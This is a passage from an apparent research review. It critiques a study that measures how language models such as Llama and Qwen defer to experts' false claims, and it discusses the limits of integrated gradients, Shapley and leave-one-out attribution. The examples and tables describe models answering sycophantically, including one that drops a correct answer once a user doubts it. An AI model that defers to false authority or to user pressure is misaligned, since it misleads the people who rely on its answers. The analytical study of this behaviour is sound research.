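| Llama-3.0-8B | 34–62% | 6 of 6 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 67–96% | 6 of 6 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47–81% | 3 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76–91% | 3 of 6 | 0.47 | −0.01 |

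A gap in the same direction in 29 of 30 configurations is very unlikely to be chance. The exact number of significant results deserves less weight. The test treats every answer as independent, but each question supplies three answers per configuration, and all 30 configurations use the same questions. The groups can also be very uneven in size. In the layout where Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct followed the claim 96.1% of the time, only about 33 of its 855 answers didn't follow it.

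The size of a model's ASI gap doesn't track how sycophantic the model is, so it can't replace the sycophancy rate as a measure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives way in at least three quarters of cases in every layout, yet the ASI separates those cases from the rest in only half of the layouts. Both can be true because a model could rely on the authority text about equally whether or not it gives way.

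Individual answers also vary a lot. In one sycophantic answer that Nguyen and colleagues print, the ten highest-scoring tokens outside the scaffold all belong to the claim, as one would expect from deference. In another example, Qwen3-8B reads a passage by Georges Clemenceau about Germany's part in the First World War. Two experts endorse option C, the correct answer is B, and the model answers C. Here nine of the ten highest scores fall on scaffold tokens, and most of the remaining attribution is on the question. Nguyen and colleagues count this answer as sycophantic too, but the model could equally have misread the passage and matched the experts' claim by coincidence.

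### The first token and the missing settings

In the Clemenceau example, the prompt's first word, "The", has the highest score, although it has nothing to do with the experts or with Germany. Its score is 101.1, three times the next highest. Nguyen and colleagues found that how often this happens depends heavily on the model. The first token ranks top in 37.4% of the answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in 0.1% of those by Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. In the base version of Llama-3.0-8B, it is among the top five 80.8% of the time. When it ranks top, its score is typically 1.4 to 1.9 times the next highest, and 28 times in the most extreme case.

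Every layout opens with scaffold, so the first token never enters the ASI directly. Nguyen and colleagues also included the random openings partly to check for this kind of effect. But when the scaffold has most of an answer's attribution, the ASI divides up only the small remainder. An index of 0.8 could then describe a small share of the total attribution, and readers couldn't tell from the index alone.

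A score of 101 is also strange because, by completeness, all the scores should sum to the change in the chosen letter's logit, which would normally be a few tens at most. Unless the plotted scores were rescaled, either large negative scores elsewhere in the prompt cancel most of the 101, or the numerical integral is inaccurate.

A completeness check would distinguish these possibilities, but the implementation details don't state the completeness error, the baseline or the number of steps. *GrAInS*, by comparison, describes its baseline as a zero or masked embedding and reports using five steps, which is few by the standards of the original method, but readers can take that into account.

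### The index explains whichever letter wins

The gap in ASI could arise even if the expert's claim has the same influence on the model in sycophantic and resistant answers. The claim names the letter being explained in a sycophantic answer, but a different letter in a resistant one. A claim that simply makes its own letter more likely will therefore get credit only in sycophantic answers.

Suppose a claim always adds 2 to the logit of the letter it names and doesn't change the others. The expert says B, and the correct answer is D. The model gets two questions, which differ only in how strongly their text supports D. The baseline logits are zero, and the biography doesn't change any logit.

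| | Question the model barely knows | Question the model knows well |
|---|---|---|
| Question text adds to D | 2 | 5 |
| Question text adds to B | 1 | 1 |
| Claim adds to B | 2 | 2 |
| Final logits | B 3, D 2 | B 3, D 5 |
| Answer | B (sycophantic) | D (resistant) |
| ASI for the chosen letter | 2/(2+1) = 0.67 | 0/(0+5) = 0 |
| Claim's contribution to the answer margin | +2 | +2 |

These contributions are additive, so integrated gradients recovers them exactly. The claim raises the answer margin by 2 on both questions, from −1 to +1 on the first and from −4 to −2 on the second. The model resists on the second only because it favors the correct answer more strongly without the claim. Yet the ASI is 0.67 on the first question and zero on the second. In a large set of such questions, the index would separate sycophantic from resistant answers perfectly, but it would be a mistake to conclude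 that the expert's claim had more influence on the sycophantic answers.

Real answers are less clear-cut. The words "The correct answer is" probably make every answer letter more likely, so authority text can get positive scores even when the model rejects the claim. The Llama-3.1 models also repeat the named letter in their sycophantic answers, yet their gap is small, so repeating the letter doesn't guarantee a large gap. It may account for most of the gap in the other models or only a little of it, and we can't tell which from the published comparison.

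The same problem affects the claim share. The claim contains the letter that the expert endorses, while the biography contains no answer letter. If the model partly copies that letter, the claim will get more credit whenever that letter is the answer being explained. A test with claims that don't contain the answer's own words would help, and Chen and colleagues include such user opinions in their work on the model's internals.

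### Two controls that would settle it

The simplest remedy is to explain the answer margin between the letter the expert named and the correct letter in both groups, since both letters are known for every prompt, whatever the model answers. In the example above, the claim then scores +2 on both questions. If the claim's average contribution in the real data were, for example, 4 points in sycophantic answers and 1 in resistant ones, that would be evidence that the claim has a stronger effect when the model answers sycophantically. Some difference would be unsurprising, because a claim with a stronger effect is more likely to flip the answer.

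It would be better to report these contributions in points than to put them back into the ASI. When the margin is the target, question tokens that support the correct answer get negative scores, which the index discards. If every token in the question favoured the correct answer, the ASI would be 1 no matter how weak the claim was.

*GrAInS* already uses a contrast. It attributes the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one, on the grounds that this better captures the model's relative preference between the two. It also reports that using a single response still works for steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states). But steering can succeed even if the scores don't allow a fair comparison between two groups of answers, so this finding doesn't justify the ASI comparison.

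In the other control, the expert endorses the correct answer, so the claim in the example would name D instead of B. The model now answers D both times, and the ASI is 2/(2+2) = 0.5 on the question it can barely answer and 2/(2+5) = 0.29 on the one it answers easily. Neither answer is sycophantic, because the model would have answered D without the expert, but both have a higher ASI than the resistant answer's zero. If real answers to correct claims also had high scores, the index would be measuring whether the claim and the answer name the same letter.

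Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, build this control into their prompts. Each question appears without a source, with a "verified source" endorsing the correct answer, and with the same source endorsing a wrong one. The two source versions use the same words with the answers swapped. They study behaviour and internal states and don't attribute answers to tokens, but their prompts would suit an attribution study well.

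Nguyen and colleagues might be able to add correct claims without generating new answers. In the appendix, they call the 855 answers in each configuration the "wrong-claim subset", selected from rows where the claim differs from the correct answer. This suggests that prompts with correct claims exist but were left out of the analysis. Using the margin would take a little more work, because the scores for the other letters require a new set of gradients unless someone saved them.

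### Claims and credentials

The claim share was higher in sycophantic answers for four of the five models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the assertion than to the expert's credentials, but the comparison between groups does not support a conclusion that strong. If the claim share rose from 0.3 in resistant answers to 0.4 in sycophantic ones, the increase would be evidence that the assertion contributes to sycophancy, but the biography would still receive 60% of the positive attribution.

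The division into blocks also doesn't fully separate the claim from the expert's credentials. The claim attributes the answer to "renowned authority in the latest research", which sounds like a credential, and in the two-expert layouts one of the claims comes from a "second renowned expert". Attribution to these words counts towards the claim, so a model whose answer depends on credentials could have a high claim share. Wording the claim as "The correct answer is A" and moving all the praise to the biography would separate the two better.

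Nguyen and colleagues also say that instruction tuning amplifies the tendency. Both Instruct models do have higher sycophancy rates than their base versions, but their effect sizes for the claim share are smaller, falling from 0.76 to 0.46 in Llama-3.0 and from 0.35 to about zero in Llama-3.1. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attribution in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be spread more evenly over the authority text.

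These results don't rule out an effect from changing the credentials. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* tests models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions and finds graded responses to personas with different levels of expertise. A biography could have a low score and still change how much weight the model gives to the claim that follows it.

### The effect of order

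Nguyen and colleagues report that rearranging the same text changes the sycophancy rate by up to 9.9 percentage points. They base this on a comparison of two layouts, "question_first" and "claim_first". The appendix lists the question first in both, although the name "claim_first" suggests otherwise, and the layouts differ only in whether the biography or the claim comes next. The table shows the sycophancy rates for these two layouts and two others, with the blocks in the order the appendix lists them.

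| Order between opening and closing | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.0-8B | Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, question, claim (default) | 57.0% | 38.2% | 75.7% | 46.9% | 83.4% |
| Question, biography, claim ("question_first") | 63.4% | 36.3% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 85.1% |
| Question, claim, biography ("claim_first") | 56.8% | 33.7% | 66.8% | 50.4% | 76.5% |
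| Question, two biographies, two claims | 70.5% | 61.4% | 96.1% | 80.6% | 90.4% |

If the appendix is right, moving the question did not cause the reported effect. All five models agreed with the claim more often when it came right before the closing instructions than when a biography separated the two. The difference ranges from 2.6 points in Llama-3.0-8B to the reported 9.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. It could arise because the claim is closer to the answer, or because the model processes the expert's biography before the claim.

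Moving the biography from before the question to after it gave a less consistent result. Four models became more sycophantic and one became slightly less so. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose by 13.5 points, more than the maximum Nguyen and colleagues report for reordering.

Adding a second expert had the most consistent large effect. Compared with the one-expert layout in the same order, the rate rose by 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 25 points in Llama-3.0-8B. The wording of the claims also changes between these layouts, so the extra expert may not explain the whole increase.

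With one expert, replacing the fixed opening with a random neutral one raised the rate in all four Llama models, by 4.5 to 16 points. The appendix makes this comparison unclear too. Its list of layouts puts the claim after the question in the version with random openings, but its example prompt for that layout puts the claim first. If the models saw the prompt in the example, the increase might come from the order and not from the opening.

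Unlike the ASI, these comparisons show what happened when the prompt changed, so they are direct evidence about replacement effects, provided we know which prompts the models received. Publishing the exact prompts with the results would remove this uncertainty.

### Guesses and the user's own beliefs

Without a neutral run, the group whose ASI is supposed to show deference also includes answers that match the claim by coincidence. Suppose the question text in the earlier example had added 4 to B and 2 to D. The model would answer B even without the expert's claim. With the claim, B's logit rises to 6, the claim gets a third of the credit, and the study counts the answer as sycophantic.

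Other researchers avoid this by also running the neutral prompt. *PARROT* compares a neutral version of each question with one in which an authority endorses a false answer, and measures how the model's confidence in both answers shifts. Kumar and Chopra count a flip only if the model answers correctly without the source and then gives the wrong answer the source endorses. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) first gets the model's unbiased answer, then suggests an option that is neither that answer nor the correct one, so a model that kept its original answer would never match the suggestion. This works even on questions the model gets wrong, which a filter for correct answers would discard.

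A neutral run would add little computation to the study. The neutral prompt doesn't depend on what the expert says, so running 285 questions on five models would take only 1,425 extra answers for a given opening and closing, none of which require gradients. Nguyen and colleagues could then calculate the ASI separately for answers that flipped and answers that merely matched. If both groups had the same high ASI, that would be further evidence that the index reflects agreement between the letters.

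The claims in the study also come from a third party rather than the user, and models may treat the two differently. Kumar and Chopra gave models the same wrong answer from a verified source and from a user claiming to be a domain expert, and the source had the larger effect in most of the eight models. Shapira and colleagues also found that credible external sources sway models far more often than the user's belief does. But when neither has any support, models follow the user more often than a neutral third party. So we can't assume that the scores for famous professors also apply to the words "I believe".

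No published study appears to have applied integrated gradients to a user's stated belief. The closest work is *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which examines attention patterns. In its example, the model correctly answers that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus, then apologises and changes its answer when the user doubts it. As the model generates its answers, the most easily steered attention heads focus on the user's disagreement and the model's own sycophantic reply. Attention patterns don't show whether the information a head draws on makes the wrong answer more or less likely, so they can't replace a signed score for the words of the user's belief.

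## Why a token's score can differ from its causal effect

All five models that Nguyen and colleagues tested agreed with a false claim more often when a second expert endorsed it. The most direct way to find out what one expert contributed to an answer is to delete that expert's claim, run the model again and see how much the output changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out. If $F(x)$ is the output for prompt $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without part $i$, the score of that part is

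$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Leave-one-out scores are replacement effects, because the researcher changes part of the prompt and measures the result. That part can be a token, a sentence or a whole biography.

Shapley scores do something similar for every combination of parts. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who earn them together. Start with none of the parts, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley score is the average of this change over all possible orders:

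$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ are added before $i$. Like integrated gradients, Shapley scores add up to the total change in the output. The widely used SHAP method estimates these scores.

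### Two experts with the same answer

Suppose two experts both assert answer B. Let $a$ be 1 if the first expert's claim is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and define $b$ the same way for the second expert. The output $F$ is 0 when the model gives the correct answer and 1 when it answers B. (On the answer-margin scale, this could be a change from −2 to +2.) Two different models could both answer B when the prompt contains both claims. An "either-claim" model answers B if at least one claim is present, so $F = a + b - ab$. A "both-claims" model answers B only if both are present, so $F = ab$.

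To compute integrated gradients from zero, we raise both values together, so that $a = b = \alpha$ all along the path. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$ in the either-claim model and $b$ in the both-claims model. The first expert's scores are therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

and by symmetry the second expert gets the same. Shapley scores come out equal too. In the either-claim model, whichever claim arrives first changes the answer and the other adds nothing. In the both-claims model, only the later arrival changes the answer. Each claim comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 0.5 in both models.

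| | Either-claim model | Both-claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $a+b-ab$ | $ab$ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Shapley | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 1 each |
| Gradient at the real prompt | 0 each | 1 each |

Deleting one claim leaves the answer unchanged in the either-claim model but makes it correct again in the both-claims model, even though the two models have identical integrated-gradients scores. An auditor who took a score of 0.5 to mean that deleting one claim would remove half of the pressure would be wrong about both models.

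The 0.5 is still a sensible way to divide the total change, from a prompt with neither claim to a prompt with both, between two claims that play the same role. Leave-one-out instead measures the effect of removing one claim while the other stays, and the gradient measures the effect of weakening one claim very slightly. The gradient matches leave-one-out here only because both formulas are straight lines in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, and it would not match on a curve that levels off.

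Leave-one-out scores can also mislead. In the either-claim model, both scores are 0, so a reader could conclude that neither expert matters, although removing both would change the answer. The scores add up to 0 in this model and 2 in the other, while the total change is 1 in both models.

Running all four prompts (neither claim, each one alone, and both) tells the models apart. The interaction

$$F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0)$$

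is −1 in the either-claim model and +1 in the both-claims model. It would be 0 if the claims added up independently. This is practical for a few passages but quickly becomes impractical for tokens. A prompt of 95 tokens has 4,465 pairs of tokens and about $4\times10^{28}$ subsets.

Interactions between parts of a prompt can also give the highest score to a part whose deletion changes nothing. In an invented example, the answer margin is −2 on the neutral prompt, 2 when only an expert asserts B, and 1 when the user states a belief in B, with or without the expert's claim. The expert's claim adds 4 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley score is the average, 2. The user's belief adds 3 when it is first and subtracts 1 when it is second, so its score is 1. The claim therefore ranks above the belief, even though deleting the claim from the full prompt leaves the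 margin at 1 and deleting the belief raises it to 2.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features above two or three, one can easily construct functions in which features irrelevant to a prediction get higher Shapley scores than relevant ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, therefore want providers of SHAP scores to add information on whether the scores connect to the prediction. They do so only if the model has no strong interactions. The cards were developed for tables of data such as medical records, but information on interactions would help readers of token scores in the same way.

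### The impossibility theorem

Even without any interaction between features, scores can be uninformative about how a model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this under three assumptions:

- The method is complete, relative either to one baseline or to an average over many.
- The method is linear. The proof uses this on models that add up a separate function of each feature, where each feature's score depends only on its own function.
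- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, which includes functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. The theorem concerns someone who must use the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to describing local behaviour, finding spurious features (ones that influence the output but shouldn't), and algorithmic recourse (working out what a person should change to get a better decision). A comparable question about sycophancy is whether the answer margin would rise if the user sounded slightly more certain.

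An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let $u$ measure how strongly the user states the belief, from 0 (no belief) to 1 (the actual prompt), and define the margins below up to a constant. In one model, the margin is $2u$. In another, it rises twice as fast to 3 at $u = 0.75$, then falls at the same rate to 2 at $u = 1$, because the model gives less weight to very insistent users. Both margins change by 2 between $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, so completeness requires a score of 2 in both models. But a slightly more insistent user would raise the margin in the first model and lower it in the second. Any rule that predicts this effect from the score alone must make the same prediction for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

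The same construction works in general. We can leave a function unchanged near the real input and alter it further away to give the score any value, or we can keep the score fixed and change how the function behaves near the input. In a model that sums separate functions of its features, we can do this for each feature in turn.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the probability that a rule predicts a rise in the margin when one occurs, and specificity is the probability that it predicts no rise when none occurs. Both are worst-case values over the class of models. Predicting a rise with probability $p$, regardless of the scores, gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1. A perfect rule would reach 2. According to the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a sum above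 1, so none is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The guarantee is about the worst model in the class, so scores could still predict local behaviour well in the language models people use. The paper's experiments use tabular data and images, so they don't settle this question for language models. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. In the example, the gradients at $u = 1$ are 2 and −4, and both have the right sign.

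Integrated gradients can still be used to answer some questions despite the theorem. In both models, the score of 2 equals the effect of removing the belief, because the belief is the only feature and removing it returns the input to the baseline. The two-experts problem is therefore separate from the theorem. It arises when someone removes a whole claim and the claims interact, whereas the theorem's counterexamples have no interactions and concern small changes near the real input.

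Some later papers describe the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) cites what appears to be the same paper as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients has both properties, and the theorem shows how little a reader can infer from a method that does.

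Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which they find can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. To test whether the model would agree more with a more certain user, we can write the prompt with "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm certain" and compare the margins. To test whether any of a large set of rewordings would restore the correct answer, we can try a random sample. If 10% of them would, then 29 randomly chosen rewordings have a 95% chance of including at least one. That takes 29 forward passes, fewer than integrated gradients needs at 50 steps, although the conclusion only covers the kinds of rewording in the set.

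### Later impossibility results

There appears to be no published rebuttal of the theorem, and later theoretical work has mostly extended the negative results. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much an explanation narrows down which function the model could be computing. They start with all the functions in some class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels.

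The prediction and gradient at a single point completely determine a linear function, but the gradient stops being informative once the function may contain tiny, steep wiggles. For example, the margin $2u + 0.01\sin(1000u)$ is never more than 0.01 from a straight line, but its gradient ranges between −8 and 12. The gradient at a single point therefore mostly reflects the wiggle and reveals almost nothing about the belief. Integrated gradients averages out the wiggles and gives the belief a score within 0.01 of 2, so it avoids this particular failure.

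Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative when the function has limited slope and curvature, and that SHAP becomes informative on shallow decision trees. A developer could disclose that the model has such a property, or show that an explanation holds across a region around the input. The paper's analysis covers tabular data. For a stated belief, the equivalent would be to recompute the scores for a dozen paraphrases and report how much the scores vary.

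However, Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always be both robust and "recourse sensitive". A method is robust if small changes to the input don't cause large changes in its scores. It is recourse sensitive, roughly, if its scores point towards a change that would produce the desired outcome whenever such a change is attainable.

Suppose a model resists both very timid and very insistent users but gives in to those in between. For a fairly timid user, only a softer tone would restore the correct answer, so the score for tone should be negative. The score should be positive for a fairly insistent user, because only a firmer tone would restore the correct answer. A score that changes smoothly between these two cases must be zero somewhere, and at that point it indicates no change in tone, even if either a softer or a firmer tone could restore the correct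 answer.

### Baselines that no user would write

Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient-based scores are associations relative to a chosen reference, and can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. For a question about the world, such as whether a higher income would help someone repay a loan, those assumptions concern how the data arose. With a language model, the experimenter controls the whole prompt and can therefore measure the effect of a particular edit without a theory of where prompts come from. But the experimenter still has to choose the edit, and the effect of replacing a token depends on what replaces it.

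In the helium example, the opinion "I believe the answer is (B)" raises the margin from −3 to 1.5. The table gives invented margins for three possible replacements for the letter.

| In place of "B" | Margin of B over D | Effect of having "B" there instead |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | −2.5 | 4.0 |
| "D", the correct letter | −6.0 | 7.5 |
| A padding embedding | −1.0 | 2.5 |

All three effects are real, but they are effects of different changes to the prompt. The comparison with "A" shows what happens if the user believes a different wrong answer, and the comparison with "D" shows what happens if the user is right. The padding result shows how the model reacts to a sentence with the answer missing, which no user would send. If we used padding as the baseline for integrated gradients, part of the score would come from the model's reaction to such unnatural input.

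Sarpong and Commey define a missing feature in three ways. The simplest replaces it with one fixed reference value. The interventional definition averages over replacement values without regard to the rest of the input, while the conditional definition averages over values that fit it. These two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. After "I believe the answer is (", the replacements would mostly be answer letters under the conditional definition, but mostly words like "the" under the interventional one, which draws on ordinary text. If all four letters were equally likely and "C" behaved like "A", the effect of "B" under the conditional definition would be about 3.9.

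*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) takes its references from similar cases that received a different decision. For a sycophantic answer, these could be similar prompts that the model answers correctly, so the scores would be based on comparisons with text that people might write. But the method still divides a joint change among the parts. If a prompt cites two experts and either one alone would be enough to produce the sycophantic answer, the method would still split the credit between them.

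Another approach is to train the model on inputs with masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* separates two requirements for a faithful attribution: the scores must predict the effect of an intervention, and the intervention must be of a kind the model encountered in training. Leave-one-out with padding meets the first requirement automatically but may fail the second. A trained mask token can meet both, though masking the user's opinion is still not equivalent to using a neutral prompt, because the mask shows the model that text of that length is missing.

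### What else changes when a word goes

Deleting a word avoids artificial embeddings but often changes how the rest of the sentence reads. Deleting "I" from "I believe the answer is (B)" leaves what reads as an order to the model, and deleting "believe" leaves an ungrammatical sentence. If D is correct and a user writes "I do not think it is D", deleting "not" makes the user endorse the correct answer. The leave-one-out score for "not" then combines the effect of removing an objection with the effect of adding an endorsement.

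This problem is worse for tokens because many are only pieces of words. Deleting one piece of a professor's surname produces a misspelling, and the model may still recognise the name. Credentials also tend to be redundant. If either "Harvard" or "Professor" is enough to make an expert credible, both can have a leave-one-out score of zero, like the claims in the either-claim model. Deleting the whole biography avoids both problems.

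Deleting tokens also changes the distance between the text before them and the text after them. In Llama and Qwen models, how much one position draws on another depends partly on the distance between them. If a ten-token opinion stands between the question and the answer, deleting it brings the question ten positions closer to the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues' results on order suggest that a claim is most effective directly before the closing instructions. Deleting a biography between them would therefore remove the credentials and also move the claim next to the instructions. If the two effects cancelled out, the sycophancy rate would stay the same, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the credentials had no influence.

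Replacing the biography with neutral text of the same length keeps the rest of the prompt in the same position. The neutral text may have its own effect, so it is better to try several replacements and report the spread of results.

### Randomised weights, attention and disagreement

Doubts about attribution scores long predate their use in studying sycophancy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, which should change any explanation of what the models had learned. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, produced nearly the same pictures because it mostly traces edges in the image.

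The same check would suit the Authority Share Index, which depends on block length as well as on the model. If a copy of Llama with random weights had the same index as the trained model, the index would be measuring the prompt's layout.

Researchers have since applied randomisation checks to other tools. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states down into features that people try to interpret. Randomised versions matched fully trained ones on some of the usual tests. Passing a randomisation check is only a minimum requirement, though. It shows that scores depend on the trained weights, but the scores can still be wrong about the effect of deleting a claim.

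Many people read attention weights as explanations, and in 2019 researchers disputed whether they should. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores in text classifiers, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so a single trained model might not be able to produce them all.

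Both papers studied small recurrent networks. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers, and information can also pass between layers without going through the heads. Researchers who study sycophancy now often change a head's output and check whether the answer changes.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six attribution methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One test used a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic. It compared the 11 words each method scored highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.

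That figure is low partly because exact agreement on rank is a strict standard. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on about 2% of ranks, so 10% would be well above chance. Overlap was higher on looser measures. For example, plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% for random rankings.

On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Much of this disagreement may arise because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. The gradient and integrated gradients differ in the same way in the two-experts example. In 86% of responses in a follow-up study, data scientists either chose between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite,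 or didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey respond with a ten-item reporting checklist that covers choices such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of a missing feature. *The Attribution Impossibility* adds that rankings can change even when the method stays the same. Over 20 retrainings of a lending model on strongly correlated features, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. This doesn't affect a score for one answer by one fixed model, but it makes it risky to generalise from that model to others. Expert credentials and confident assertions often occur together in text, so two models with the same sycophancy rate could differ in how much they depend on each.

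*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that attribution methods agree more often. Practitioners then have fewer conflicts to resolve, but agreement doesn't establish that the scores predict the effect of an edit. Integrated gradients and Shapley scores already agree perfectly on the two experts, yet neither shows whether a model would change its answer if one claim were removed.

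## How well scores predict the effect of changing tokens

Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong about how an edit affects the output, so researchers test the scores by changing the prompt. They delete, mask or replace some tokens, run the model again and compare the change in its output with the scores. Researchers call the scores faithful if the two match. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a strict standard by requiring the predicted change to be within a fixed tolerance of the actual one. Most tests check only whether higher-scoring tokens have larger effects, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large can still pass.

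### Deleting and keeping the top-ranked tokens

Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of an answer falls when the researcher deletes the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency measures how well those tokens support the answer on their own. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.8 on the biased prompt, 0.3 without the five top tokens, and 0.7 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is 0.5, and the probability falls by only 0.1 in the sufficiency test, so the scores do well on both. Deletion and insertion curves extend these tests by removing or restoring tokens a few at a time in order of score.

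Passing the comprehensiveness test shows that the deleted tokens matter as a group, though not necessarily for the reason a reader assumes. For example, a method can do well just by ranking "My answer is" highest, since those words support every answer letter. In the sufficiency test, a fragment such as "(B) My answer is" may be enough to make the model repeat B, regardless of who asserted it.

Deleting tokens also tends to leave broken text unlike anything in training, so the output may change a lot only because the model responds erratically to such text. Deleting randomly chosen tokens is a useful control because it breaks the text too.

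Huang and Chan (2026) include this control in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time from film reviews and yes/no questions and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. The table gives the area under each curve, which is roughly the average flip rate.

| | Integrated gradients | Random scores |
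|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Llama-3.1-8B (higher is better) | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Deletion, Mistral-7B (higher is better) | 0.252 | 0.238 |
| Insertion, Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| Insertion, Mistral-7B (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.224 |

Integrated gradients was clearly better than chance at finding tokens that restore the answer, but deleting its top tokens did little more damage than deleting random ones. With Llama, it did slightly worse than random deletion on both sets of film reviews. This difference between restoring and deleting may arise because a favourable review contains many words of praise, so a few are enough to restore the verdict, but deleting those few leaves plenty of others.

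### Soft masking

Zhao and Shan (2024) tried to make these tests gentler by masking tokens at random. Each token has a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the test keeps its embedding with probability $s$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original prompt and on the masked one. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

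$D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is set to zero. $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when tokens are kept with probability $s$, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when they are kept with probability $1-s$. Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. In the version that Huang and Chan describe, every masked prompt contains all-zero embeddings, so the input is still unlike ordinary text.

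The measures have another flaw. A method that gives every token a score of 0.9 contains no information about which tokens matter, but the sufficiency test would keep 90% of the prompt and the output would barely change. Huang and Chan found this problem in practice when they tested Llama on film reviews:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
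| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing zeroes a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. Random scores did better than both value zeroing and integrated gradients in this comparison, apparently because random scoring keeps far more words.

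To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the prompt. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.36 without changing their order. They repeat the test at 19 levels, from 5% to 95%, and average the results over five datasets.

After the correction, integrated gradients did better than random scores on sufficiency in Llama-3.1-70B (0.601 to 0.510) and in the two smaller models (0.504 to 0.427 and 0.458 to 0.365). On comprehensiveness, it did better than random scores in one of the smaller models (0.864 to 0.779), tied in the other (0.499), and did worse in the 70B model (0.366 to 0.377). Raw attention had the best average sufficiency in the 70B model, while gradient-based methods led in the two smaller ones.

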